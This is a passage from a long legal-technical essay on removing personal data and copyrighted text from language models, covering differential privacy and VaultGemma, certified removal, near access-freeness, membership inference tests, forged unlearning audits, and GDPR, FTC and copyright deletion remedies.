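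*Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (Domingo-Ferrer, Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) explains that no later processing of a differentially private result can weaken the guarantee. People can compress the weights, read the internal layers or retrain the model on other facts, and the bound for the original record still holds. Approximate unlearning often fails these tests. But the epsilons add up when a developer reuses the same records. Two models trained on the same page, each with an epsilon of 2, have a combined epsilon of 4, so a company that releases a new private model trained on the same records every year weakens its guarantee with each release.

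### Clipping and noise

Developers usually achieve differential privacy by changing the way a model learns from each batch of text. For every record $i$ in the batch, the program calculates a separate gradient $g_i$. It shortens any gradient longer than a limit $C$, adds the gradients together, and then adds random noise:

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{m}\left(\sum_{i} g_i \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right).$$

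Here $m$ is the expected batch size and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. With $C = 1$, an unusual record whose gradient has length 8 counts no more than a record whose gradient has length 1. Clipping limits how far one record can move the sum, and the noise hides whether it moved the sum. Choosing each batch at random also helps hide the record's effect, because an observer doesn't know which steps used it.

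The noise matters less in a large batch because it is spread over many records. Google trained VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion weights, for 100,000 steps with about 518,000 text sequences per batch. In *VaultGemma*, a blog post about the project, Sinha and McKenna (2025) advise developers to train a much smaller model with much larger batches than they would without differential privacy.

### What counts as one record

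The *VaultGemma* technical report (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) gives an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of at most $1.1 \times 10^{-10}$. The protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. To make these sequences, the software splits long documents and packs short ones together. It may also sample the same document up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources, and each repeat counts as a separate unit under the guarantee.

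If the software sampled each of the woman's three pages twice, and each copy fit in its own sequence, she would appear in six protected units. Her bound would be epsilon 12, a factor of about 163,000, before counting the blog.

The protected unit therefore matters as much to a lawyer as epsilon does. The GDPR gives rights to a person and copyright protects a work, but VaultGemma's guarantee covers a sequence of text. Sinha and McKenna state that the model "essentially does not know" a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally provide a fact that many sequences contain. The first claim is somewhat overstated, because the guarantee allows one sequence to change the probability of an output by a factor of 7.4.

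They recommend protecting users instead where a developer can match data to people. This would work for someone who let a company train on her chats, since the company could treat all her conversations as one unit. It works less well for the woman with the conviction, because newspapers wrote the pages about her. If the "user" is whoever supplied a text, pages about her from three newspapers would count as three units.

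*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, describes a third option, in which the unit of privacy is a secret, wherever it occurs. That would fit the woman's conviction, but the developer would need to know which texts reveal it. According to the guide, secrets can still leak when the unit is a user.

Newer private training methods have the same limitation. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) applies differential privacy to a later stage of training, in which a small language model learns from rewards. Its guarantee "protects one prompt, not one person", and it weakens with each additional prompt from the same person.

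### How VaultGemma performed

Sinha and colleagues tested VaultGemma on about a million samples of its training data. They gave it 50 tokens from each sample and checked whether it produced the next 50. It reproduced none, either exactly or with up to 10% of the text changed, whereas every earlier Gemma model in the comparison reproduced some.

But a random sample contains few of the texts that a model is most likely to memorise. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi therefore chose passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection of training text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of 14,460 passages exactly. Llama 3.2 1B, which is about the same size, completed 10.7%, and the larger Gemma 2 2B completed 10.9%. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%.

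This doesn't break the guarantee, which offers little protection to text that appears in many sequences. The researchers could not check whether VaultGemma had trained on these passages, and a model can sometimes complete ordinary text it has never seen. But in one case it completed a SHA-1 hash, a string of characters that looks random, which it is unlikely to have guessed. The researchers also obtained real people's details from 2 of 200 prompts, but acknowledge that this does not prove memorisation.

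Training with differential privacy also made VaultGemma much less capable. The table compares its percentage scores with those of a recent model trained without it and those of GPT-2, from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| Easier science questions (ARC-E) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |

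Sinha and colleagues put the overall gap at roughly five years of progress. Some of the loss on trivia is probably inherent in the method, since a procedure that limits the effect of each text will struggle to learn facts that few texts mention, whether an obscure scientific result or a private woman's conviction.

### Private models since VaultGemma

No one seems to have pretrained a larger language model with differential privacy since. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the software behind VaultGemma, reports that Google has used differential privacy to fine-tune models with several billion weights. Private fine-tuning protects only the data used in that step, not anything the original model had already memorised.

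Differential privacy can protect the fine-tuning data itself better than the formal bound suggests. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) added 800 email addresses and phone numbers to the training data of four small models, some once and others up to 50 times. They then prompted each model with the text that preceded the address or number. Without differential privacy, two of the models revealed at least half of the details that appeared ten times in the data. With clipping alone, one of the two reached that level at 20 appearances and the other at 50. With both clipping and noise, at an epsilon of 5, none of the four models revealed any of the details, even those that appeared 50 times.

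The formal bound for 50 repeats is epsilon 250, which corresponds to a factor with more than a hundred digits, so it could not have predicted this result. A weak bound allows for leakage but does not imply that it will happen. The finding covers three passes over the fine-tuning data and an attacker who can only send prompts. Some of the passages that VaultGemma completed may have appeared far more than 50 times in its training data.

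Private models can also make more unsupported claims, which matters under the GDPR's accuracy principle. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-J on Wikipedia articles and had it write its own. For AI topics that were new to the model, an automatic check found support for 37.7% of its claims after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% after private fine-tuning with an epsilon of 16, and 31.6% with an epsilon of 8. The original model, which had not been trained on the articles, scored 32.9%. The check was an imperfect substitute for human judgment, but human readers also found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles.

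The noise spreads probability over more words, including wrong ones, so a differentially private model might produce text accusing the woman of a different crime, just as a model changed with NPO might.

### Certified removal

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, developed a way to delete a record after training without paying for a full retraining. For a record $x$, their definition requires

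$$e^{-\varepsilon} \;\le\; \frac{\Pr[\text{Unlearn}(\text{Train}(D), x) \in B]}{\Pr[\text{Train}(D \setminus \{x\}) \in B]} \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}$$

for every set $B$ of possible models. An epsilon of zero is exact unlearning. A looser version adds a delta. If the developer trained the model with differential privacy, it already meets the definition for any single record, and the developer can answer the request by doing nothing.

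Getting the new weights close to those of a retrained model isn't enough. Guo and colleagues describe a simple model in which one weight is above zero only if a particular record was in the training set. An update might reduce that weight from 5 to 0.001, which is almost right, but anyone who reads the weight can still tell that the record was there.

Their method starts from weights $w^*$ that minimise the loss on the whole training set. It then takes one step towards the minimum for the remaining data:

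$$w^- = w^* + H^{-1}\Delta .$$

Here $\Delta$ is the deleted record's contribution to the gradient, and $H$ is a matrix that describes the curvature of the loss on the remaining data. For example, a model with a single weight might estimate the average of 3, 5 and 10 by minimising half the sum of squared errors, which gives a weight of 6. To delete the 10, the developer calculates $\Delta = 6 - 10 = -4$ and $H = 2$, so the new weight is $6 - 4/2 = 4$, the average of 3 and 5.

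The step is exact here because the loss is quadratic. For logistic regression, a common method for sorting records into two classes, the step slightly misses the new minimum. Guo and colleagues proved a limit on the remaining error, which shrinks as the training set grows. But even a small error can reveal information about the deleted record, as *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) also stresses. The developer therefore adds a random term to the loss before training, large enough to hide any error within the limit. A developer who left out that term can't certify a removal later without retraining.

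Errors accumulate over successive deletions, and the developer must retrain once their total exceeds what the noise can hide. In a test on a million scene photographs, the method allowed more than 10,000 deletions before retraining. Each deletion took about half a second, while retraining took 124 seconds. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%. The method removed data only from a simple classifier, which used visual features that another model had learned from public pictures.

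### Why the proof stops short of language models

The proof needs a convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Retraining always leads to that point, so the developer can calculate how far the update missed it. A deep network's loss has many valleys, and retraining could end in a different one from the update. A small gradient after the update therefore does not show that the model is near where retraining would have taken it.

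The calculation is also far too large for a model with 70 billion weights, because the matrix $H$ would have about $5 \times 10^{21}$ entries. Even simpler models can need more work than the original method assumed. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) found that, when the number of weights is large relative to the number of records, removing one record takes at least two such steps to keep predictions accurate.

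Guo and colleagues suggested training the deep part of a network with differential privacy and applying their removal update only to the last layer. With an epsilon of about 0.1, this approach reached 71.2% accuracy on photographs of house numbers, compared with 22.7% for a network trained entirely with differential privacy.

Researchers have since extended certificates to whole networks. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues discuss two examples. Rewind-to-Delete returns to an earlier point in training and continues on the retained data. It works with non-convex losses but assumes that the loss changes smoothly. A second method fine-tunes the network on retained data with clipping and noise, and does not need that assumption. However, accuracy can fall noticeably as the network grows, which is a serious obstacle for a large language model.

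In theory, a form of gradient ascent can be exact. *Machine Unlearning for Gibbs Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Bermudez, Perlaza and Esnaola, 2026) studies an idealised learner that picks its weights at random, favouring those with a low loss. It proves that raising the loss on the forget set by the right amount, with a penalty for moving away from the original distribution, gives the same distribution as retraining. The proof applies to a distribution over all possible models, whereas a company has one set of weights.

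### Whether anonymising is erasing

Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues argue that the law requires less than unlearning. Anonymous information falls outside the GDPR, so in their view a company that anonymises someone's data has satisfied the right to erasure. Austria's regulator accepted a similar argument in 2018. On its *VaultGemma* product page, Google DeepMind claims only that the model "helps ensure privacy compliance".

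Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues propose that the developer first disguise the training records. The developer can add noise to them, or shuffle identifying details within groups of at least $k$ similar people, so that nobody can link a record to its owner with a probability above $1/k$. The developer trains a base model on the disguised records, then fine-tunes it on the originals to improve accuracy. When a person asks for erasure, the developer repeats the fine-tuning from the base model without that person's original record, so the record affects the new model only through its disguised version.

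In tests on tables and images, this approach took much less computation than exact unlearning. It would help a clinic more than a chatbot company, because text such as news reports isn't divided into separate fields for a name, an age and a diagnosis. The model in use also has no such protection until someone makes a request.

The EDPB's proposed comparison of models trained with and without one person's data gives the legal argument some support. Differential privacy limits almost the same difference between models. Suppose that models trained without any data about the woman would, on average, give "fraud" a probability of 0.03 after her name. If the guarantee covered everything about her with an epsilon of 2, that average could rise to about 0.22, which would leave room for a substantial disclosure. With an epsilon of 0.1, it could rise only to 0.033, so the guarantee would be strong evidence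 that the weights are anonymous with respect to her.

The opposing argument is that bounding the influence of personal data does not erase the data. Article 17 requires a controller to erase personal data and sets no epsilon below which remaining influence is acceptable, so a company can't keep some of that influence just because it is small. This argument is clearly right for the training files and the retrieval index, which differential privacy leaves unchanged. It is less persuasive for the weights, because Article 17 applies to them only if they contain personal data, and the test for whether they do already depends on likelihood.

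Anonymisation could therefore make erasure from the weights unnecessary, but only if the privacy guarantee has a small epsilon and covers all the training data about a person. VaultGemma's guarantee meets neither condition. To extend it to cover people, Google would need to know which sequences concern the same person, and web text rarely includes that information. Even a sufficient guarantee would disappoint someone who had withdrawn her consent.

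### Near access-freeness and the copied lyric

Copyright may need a different guarantee, because a model may learn what a song is about as long as it doesn't reproduce the words. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed near access-freeness, which compares a model's outputs with those of a "safe" model that never had access to the work. If the guarantee has strength $k$, then for any prompt,

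$$\Pr[\text{model copies the work}] \;\le\; 2^{k}\,\Pr[\text{safe model copies the work}] .$$

Suppose a safe model assigns a probability of one in eight to each of the 50 tokens in the songwriter's second verse. It would then print the verse with probability $2^{-150}$. With $k = 20$, the protected model would print it with probability at most $2^{-130}$, which is still negligible.

To build such a model, the developer splits the training set in two and trains a model on each half. For each possible answer, the combined model takes the lower of the two probabilities, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If the lyric is in only one half, the model trained on that half may print it often, but the other almost never will, so the combined model uses the other's low probability. A more practical version generates an answer with an ordinary model and rejects it if either of the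 other two assigns it a much lower probability.

The definition proposed by Vyas and colleagues is a form of output suppression with a mathematical bound. They acknowledge that a model whose weights encoded its entire training set could meet the definition, because it concerns only the model's outputs. Meeting it would therefore be little use against the Munich court's view that memorised lyrics in the weights are themselves copies.

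*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) shows that the definition can fail even for outputs. It limits what each answer reveals, but a user can ask many questions. Cohen constructed one model that satisfies the definition and still lets a user recover the whole training set word for word, and another that prints a protected work when the prompt contains only its ideas. These models are deliberately bad, and Cohen accepts that the method may still be useful in practice.

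The legal objections are broader. As Cohen reports, Elkin-Koren and colleagues argue that copyright cannot be reduced to privacy, because a mathematical measure of influence misses much of what courts consider. Katherine Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann object that a copier has no defence merely because it could have copied the same work from elsewhere. Vyas and colleagues leave open whether courts would accept their standard.

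Cohen's alternative asks whether a careful user would have copied a work by accident if the model had never trained on it. Differential privacy then limits how much training on the work can raise that risk. The bound is approximately

$$e^{\varepsilon} \times \beta \times N,$$

where $\beta$ is the chance of accidental copying without access to the work and $N$ is the number of copyrighted works in the training data. With an epsilon of 5 and 200,000 works, a chance of one in a billion could rise to about 3%. Cohen describes the result as mostly of theoretical interest.

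It also requires a "golden" dataset, in which no more than one item contains or derives from any given copyrighted work. The songwriter's much-reprinted lyric fails this condition. With 300 copies in separate records, an epsilon of 2 per record becomes 600 for the lyric. Near access-freeness has the same problem, since a random split of the data would almost certainly put copies in both halves, so both models could memorise the words. To be sure that at least one model was trained without the lyric, the developer would need 301 models, each trained on a separate share of the data.

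Vyas and colleagues suggest grouping similar texts so that all copies of a work end up in the same part of the data. This would help with exact reprints, but quotations, parodies and altered versions are harder to find. If a developer could reliably find every copy and keep only one, they could also remove that one.

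## Proving compliance and ordering a model deleted

If the company tells the woman that it has removed her conviction from the model, she can't confirm this by questioning the chatbot, because a filter would also stop it from mentioning the conviction. A regulator can investigate further, since Article 58(1) of the GDPR lets it demand information, carry out audits and enter premises to inspect equipment. A songwriter who sues can ask the court to order the company to hand over documents. An outside auditor usually sees only what the company agrees to show.

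### What an investigator can check

Training records are the best place to start. If the company kept a list of the web pages it trained on, a search for the woman's three links shows whether they are on it, though the list includes only what the company says it used. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the authors learned from the company's own records and staff, not from questioning Claude, which pirate libraries it had copied. Missing records count against a company under the GDPR, because the company has to demonstrate that it complied.

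An unlearning log can show that engineers ran a particular method on the three pages on a particular day, but not that the method worked. Grasshoff and colleagues found no standard way to verify unlearning. According to Marino and colleagues, comparing models with retrained ones is computationally infeasible at large scale, so researchers use substitutes such as accuracy scores and simulated attacks.

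Extraction tests can prove that information is still in a model's weights, but a failed extraction doesn't prove that the information is gone. The tests work best with a concrete starting point, such as an output that someone has reported. The EDPB suggests that developers let people report outputs that repeat their data, along with the circumstances that produced them, so that the developer can reproduce the problem and assess ways to make the model unlearn the data. The woman could send her prompt, the date and the name of the model. An auditor could then repeat the prompt before and after the developer changes the model, with web search and filters switched off, and try other wordings.

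### Why the weights cannot prove deletion

Even full access to the weights doesn't solve the problem, because different training data can produce the same weights. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, trace this to the way training averages over batches of examples. Each step changes the weights $w_t$ by

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} g_i ,$$

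where $g_i$ is the gradient of example $i$, $b$ is the number of examples in the batch and $\eta$ is the size of the step. Only the average matters. In a model with a single weight, a batch with gradients 2, 4 and 9 has an average of 5, and so does a batch with gradients 3, 5 and 7. If the 9 came from the woman's page, the second batch produces the same new weight without it.

If a model counts as having unlearned her page whenever training without it could have produced the same weights, a company might claim to have met the definition without changing anything.

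An auditor can ask for a log of the retraining, with saved copies of the model and the batch used at each step. The auditor then repeats a step and accepts it if the result lands within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the next saved copy. However, Thudi and colleagues showed how a dishonest company could forge such a log from its original training run. For each step that used the unwanted record, the company draws many batches from the remaining data, calculates the update that each would have caused, and logs the batch whose update is closest to the original, leaving the saved models unchanged.

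They tried this on a small network that reads handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, the forged steps differed from the true ones by about $10^{-6}$. The error stayed below $10^{-4}$ even when the replacements came from a pool of only 1,000 images. Forging also takes little compute. If a model saw each of the woman's three pages once and the company tried 1,000 batches for each, the company would need 3,000 gradient calculations, far fewer than retraining a large model takes.

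These were early results, and forging may not work as well on a large language model. The attack also depends on the auditor's tolerance, $\varepsilon$, which Thudi and colleagues assume can't be zero because different hardware rounds numbers differently. Abdullah X's replay system has since matched a reference run bit for bit, which suggests that an auditor who controls the hardware could demand an exact match. A forged batch would then have to reproduce every weight exactly.

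The argument offers the woman some reassurance. If ordinary text could have replaced her pages at every training step with the same result, the weights probably reveal little about her. The argument offers less reassurance to the user who withdrew consent, because she objects to the training itself.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor has to check the process. They suggest verifiable computation, cryptographic methods that prove which data a calculation used. That would not be enough alone, since a company could honestly run a calculation on data it had picked to imitate the old result. The auditor would also need to control where the data came from. Certified removal needs the same scrutiny because its guarantee depends on random noise, and the finished weights don't show whether the developer followed the certified procedure.

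This favours methods that leave a record others can check. *Forget Me Not?*, by Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, recommends lighter filters for everyday safety but exact or certified unlearning for legally significant requests, partly because this gives the company a record it can defend in an audit. That record is much stronger evidence if someone outside the company observed the unlearning.

### Membership tests

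Most membership tests use the probabilities a model assigns to a text's tokens, since training on the text tends to raise them. Many chatbots don't reveal these probabilities, so an outsider may need the weights or a regulator's help.

The AUC of such a test is the chance that it ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training set, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The false positive rate, which matters more in court, is the share of outside texts that the test wrongly flags as training texts.

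Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran the test under highly favourable conditions. They trained more than 4,000 comparison models on different samples of web text to measure how a model's response to a passage differs depending on whether it was trained on that passage. With models trained in the usual way, in a single pass over the data, the AUC never reached 0.7. For the largest model, with about a billion weights, it was 0.553. Repetition made membership easier to detect. When a small model was trained on half the data twice instead of all of it once, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. Success at detecting membership did not correlate with success at extraction, so a poor result on one is little evidence about the other.

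Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, came closer to the conditions of a real dispute. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage of the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model, and inserted documents of their own. They drew these from 7,814 pairs matched by source, length and difficulty, using a coin flip to choose which document in each pair to insert. They compared the resulting model with the official one, which was trained on the same data in the same order without the insertions.

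For new documents inserted once, the test had an AUC of 0.767, but at a false positive rate of 1% it caught only 3.8% of the documents the model had trained on. If an investigator tested 1,000 documents, 100 of them from the training data, the test would correctly flag about four and wrongly flag about nine, so only about 30% of its positive results would be right. Better statistics and a separate threshold for each type of document raised the detection rate to 31.4%. But these results relied on a comparison model that no real claimant has, and tests without any comparison model did little better than guessing.

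In the same experiment, scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues had left out of the training data also became more probable, because the model had trained on similar papers. This shift was nearly twice as large as the effect of inserting a paper. A claimant therefore proves very little by showing only that a model assigns her text a higher probability than an older model did.

Membership tests work much better on collections. With 13 matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on one side of each pair. They needed 14 pairs when they used a separately trained comparison model, and 87 when they used the published model from before that stage of training. A newspaper with thousands of articles might have enough pairs, but the woman has only three pages. Repetition also helps, since the test detected most papers once the model had seen them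 somewhere between four and eight times. The test is therefore more likely to help the songwriter.

Fine-tuned models are another exception. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that they are significantly more vulnerable to these tests. The tests could therefore be more useful to a patient whose clinic fine-tuned a small model on its records.

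A test that performs well in the laboratory may still not prove that a model was trained on a disputed text. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) points out that measuring how often the test gives a false positive would require retraining the developer's model without that text and running the test again. Researchers often use texts written after the model's training as a substitute, but the test may then detect only that those texts are newer. Unpublished drafts are no better for comparison, because other people quote and discuss the published article, and the model may have trained on those quotations and discussions instead. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) adds that near-copies make it unclear what counts as being in the training set. A text outside the set may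 overlap heavily with one inside it, and a paraphrase can preserve a secret without matching any text.

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence: extraction of long passages, watermarks, and random markers that the owner adds before publication. Suppose a newspaper gives each article a random nine-digit number. It later asks how probable the model finds that number compared with all the others. If the model never trained on it, the chance that the real number ranks among the top $k$ of $N$ possibilities is at most

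$$\frac{k}{N}.$$

With a billion possible numbers, a number would rank in the top 1,000 by luck at most once in a million times. If the company said it had retrained without the newspaper's articles, such a rank would be strong evidence that the company had missed some copies or had not retrained at all. A low rank would prove much less, since the company could have removed the numbers before training. The woman can't add a marker to old reports that she doesn't control.

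### What a European regulator can order

Article 58(2) of the GDPR lets a regulator issue warnings, reprimands and fines. The regulator can also order a company to honour someone's request, to change its processing in a specified way by a specified date, to stop processing, or to erase personal data. The article does not mention AI models.

Under the EDPB's 2024 opinion, a regulator that finds unlawful training may fine the developer, temporarily limit the processing, or order the developer to erase the part of the dataset that it processed unlawfully. Where that isn't possible, the regulator may order the erasure of the whole dataset, the model, or both, if that is proportionate. It can consider the risk to people, the gravity of the breach, the amount of data, whether a remedy is technically and financially feasible, and what the developer could do to repair the breach, such as retraining.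 The regulator can order erasure on its own initiative, without a request from the woman.

An infringement finding can also affect a developer's customers. The EDPB expects a company that deploys someone else's model to check whether a regulator or court has found that the developer trained it unlawfully. If the model still contains personal data and the customer relies on legitimate interests, the unlawful training counts against the customer in the balancing test.

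Even if the developer later anonymises the model, which would take its operation outside the GDPR, the regulator can still act on the original training. It is less clear whether the regulator could order the developer to delete a model that no longer contains personal data. Under the opinion, all the regulator's measures remain available for the earlier breach, but there is no example of their use against an anonymous model. National law may be stricter. The EDPB cites an Italian rule that data processed in breach of data protection law cannot be used.

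No European regulator seems to have ordered the deletion of a large language model. In August 2024, after Ireland's Data Protection Commission took X to court, the company agreed to stop using certain European users' posts to train its chatbot, Grok. The agreement restricted the use of data, which is much easier than dealing with what a model has already learned from them.

Orders to erase data can be hard to enforce. In 2022 the CNIL fined Clearview AI, an American company that sells face searches of scraped photographs, €20 million and ordered it to delete data about people in France. The next year the CNIL fined the company a further €5.2 million because it had sent no proof that it had complied.

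### Model deletion orders in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has made companies delete algorithms built with unlawfully collected data, a remedy known as algorithmic disgorgement. Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024), a law firm's review, traces the remedy to the 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that harvested Facebook users' data. The consultancy had already collapsed by then, so the 2021 case against Everalbum was a better test of the remedy.

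Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. According to the FTC, it turned on face recognition automatically for most users, who could not turn it off, and kept the photographs of people who had deactivated their accounts after promising to delete them. The company had to delete those photographs, the "face embeddings" (numerical descriptions of faces) derived from photographs used without proper consent, and the models and algorithms it had developed with its users' pictures. World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement* quotes Commissioner Rohit Chopra, who wrote that the company had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". Chopra complained that earlier settlements had let companies keep technology that got much of its value from improperly obtained data.

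Later orders used the same remedy for other kinds of breach:

| Company | What the FTC alleged | What had to go, besides data |
|---|---|---|
| WW International and Kurbo (2022) | A weight-loss app collected children's data without proper parental consent | Models and algorithms built with those data |
| Edmodo (2023) | An education platform used children's data for advertising without proper consent | Models and algorithms built with data collected without consent |
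| Ring (2023) | A camera company let staff view private videos and trained algorithms on them without consent | Models and algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed |
| Rite Aid (2023) | A pharmacy chain's face recognition wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters | Models and algorithms derived from the customers' images |

The Everalbum order covered any model developed "in whole or in part" with the unlawfully collected data, and gave the company 90 days to destroy it. MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms* reported that the company also had to file a compliance report after a year, which the FTC agreed to make public at the World Privacy Forum's request. In January 2022 the company, by then called Paravision, reported that it had deleted the models. This report is the company's own statement that it complied, though Mintz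 treats it as proof that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms. An inspector could confirm that particular files were gone from particular servers, but would have more trouble ruling out a copy or a newer model built from the old one.

These were mostly specialised products, and the unlawful data was often central to them. If applied to a chatbot, the words "in whole or in part" could require deleting a model with 70 billion weights because of three news pages.

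The FTC has since become more cautious. It set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, which makes AI writing software. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* interprets this as a shift in the agency's approach to AI, although the order was not about deleting a model. In March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador called deleting data and algorithms one of "the more extreme measures" and said a remedy has to solve the problem, but he did not rule out any option. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* notes that on the same day, the FTC announced a settlement in which the dating service OkCupid and Match Group Americas agreed to stop allegedly deceptive practices.

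The FTC still orders companies to delete data. In June 2026, after a breach exposed the data of more than 10.1 million students, it ordered an education technology company to delete data the company didn't need (Mealey's, *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach*, 2026). The case concerned poor security and unnecessary storage, so deletion was a natural remedy.

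### Destruction under copyright law

American copyright law had a destruction remedy long before AI. Under section 503(b) of the Copyright Act (17 U.S.C. 503), a court may, in its final judgment, order the destruction or another reasonable disposition of copies made or used in violation of the owner's rights. It may do the same with plates, moulds, master recordings and "other articles" that could be used to reproduce those copies. Section 503(a) lets the court impound all of these while the case is pending.

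A songwriter could try to apply either part of the rule to a model. She could argue that the weights are themselves an infringing copy, which American courts have not settled, or that they resemble a printing plate because they can produce more copies of her lyric. The second argument avoids the dispute over whether the weights store the lyric, but she would still need to prove that there are infringing copies and that the model could reproduce them. Destroying a printing plate for one song is also much easier to justify than destroying a model that does millions of other jobs, and the word "may" in the rule leaves that decision to the judge.

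The *New York Times*, in its 2023 complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft, sought the destruction of models and training sets containing its work. The *Bartz* settlement was much narrower. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and Judge Alsup gave preliminary approval in September 2025. The company also agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and copies made from those files, within 30 days after final judgment, unless it had a legal duty to preserve them.

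The settlement did not require Anthropic to destroy or retrain any Claude model. After Alsup's fair use ruling, only the claim about the pirated library remained. The settlement released only past claims and did not cover infringing outputs.

A company can agree to retire a model in a commercial deal, without a court order. When Warner Music settled with Suno in November 2025, the companies announced that Suno would launch licensed models in 2026 and then withdraw its existing ones. Withdrawing a model ends public use of its weights but does not by itself delete them.

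The terms of the Munich court's July 2026 order against Suno go further, because they bar the company from storing six compositions in its model's parameters. But compliance may be difficult to verify. If Suno installs a good filter, GEMA can no longer test from outside whether the songs are still in the weights, and would need access to the model without the filter.

### How much should unlawful training cost?

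Deleting a whole model over a few records looks excessive. The developer would have to pay for retraining, and everyone who relies on the model would lose it in the meantime. If a single unlawful page were enough to justify deletion, almost any model trained on the open web could be ordered deleted. Deletion might also achieve little if people have already downloaded the model.

A weaker alternative to deletion is to let the company keep the model and add a filter. FTC Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter defended deletion, arguing that companies should not profit from data they collected illegally or from algorithms developed with it. Without a penalty like this, a company could train first, wait for complaints and block the answers that people object to. Companies that had asked for consent or paid for licences would be at a disadvantage.

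Hutson and colleagues want remedies to range from targeted unlearning to deleting the model, depending on how serious the harm and the breach are. They also warn against letting an incomplete technical fix replace accountability. Varying the remedy is better than applying a single rule to every case. Everalbum built face recognition from its users' photographs, so deleting the models took away what the company had gained. A chatbot developer gained almost nothing from the woman's three pages, so deleting its model would punish it for something other than using them.

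The EDPB's factors support the same conclusion, though giving too much weight to cost would favour the largest models, as it does with erasure requests. A fine can remove part of the profit when deletion would be excessive, and *Bartz* shows that unlawful copying can be very expensive even when the developer keeps its models.

A regulator could also compromise on timing. Article 58 lets the regulator set a date for compliance, so it could require a developer to leave the unlawful data out of its next model and retire the old one when the replacement is ready. Developers replace their models often, so this would cost much less than immediate deletion. The regulator would have to forbid the developer from starting the new model from the old weights or training it on the old model's answers. Grasshoff and colleagues describe continually updated models as a branching chain in which each version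 depends on the ones before it. An order that named only the original model would leave the later versions built from it in use.
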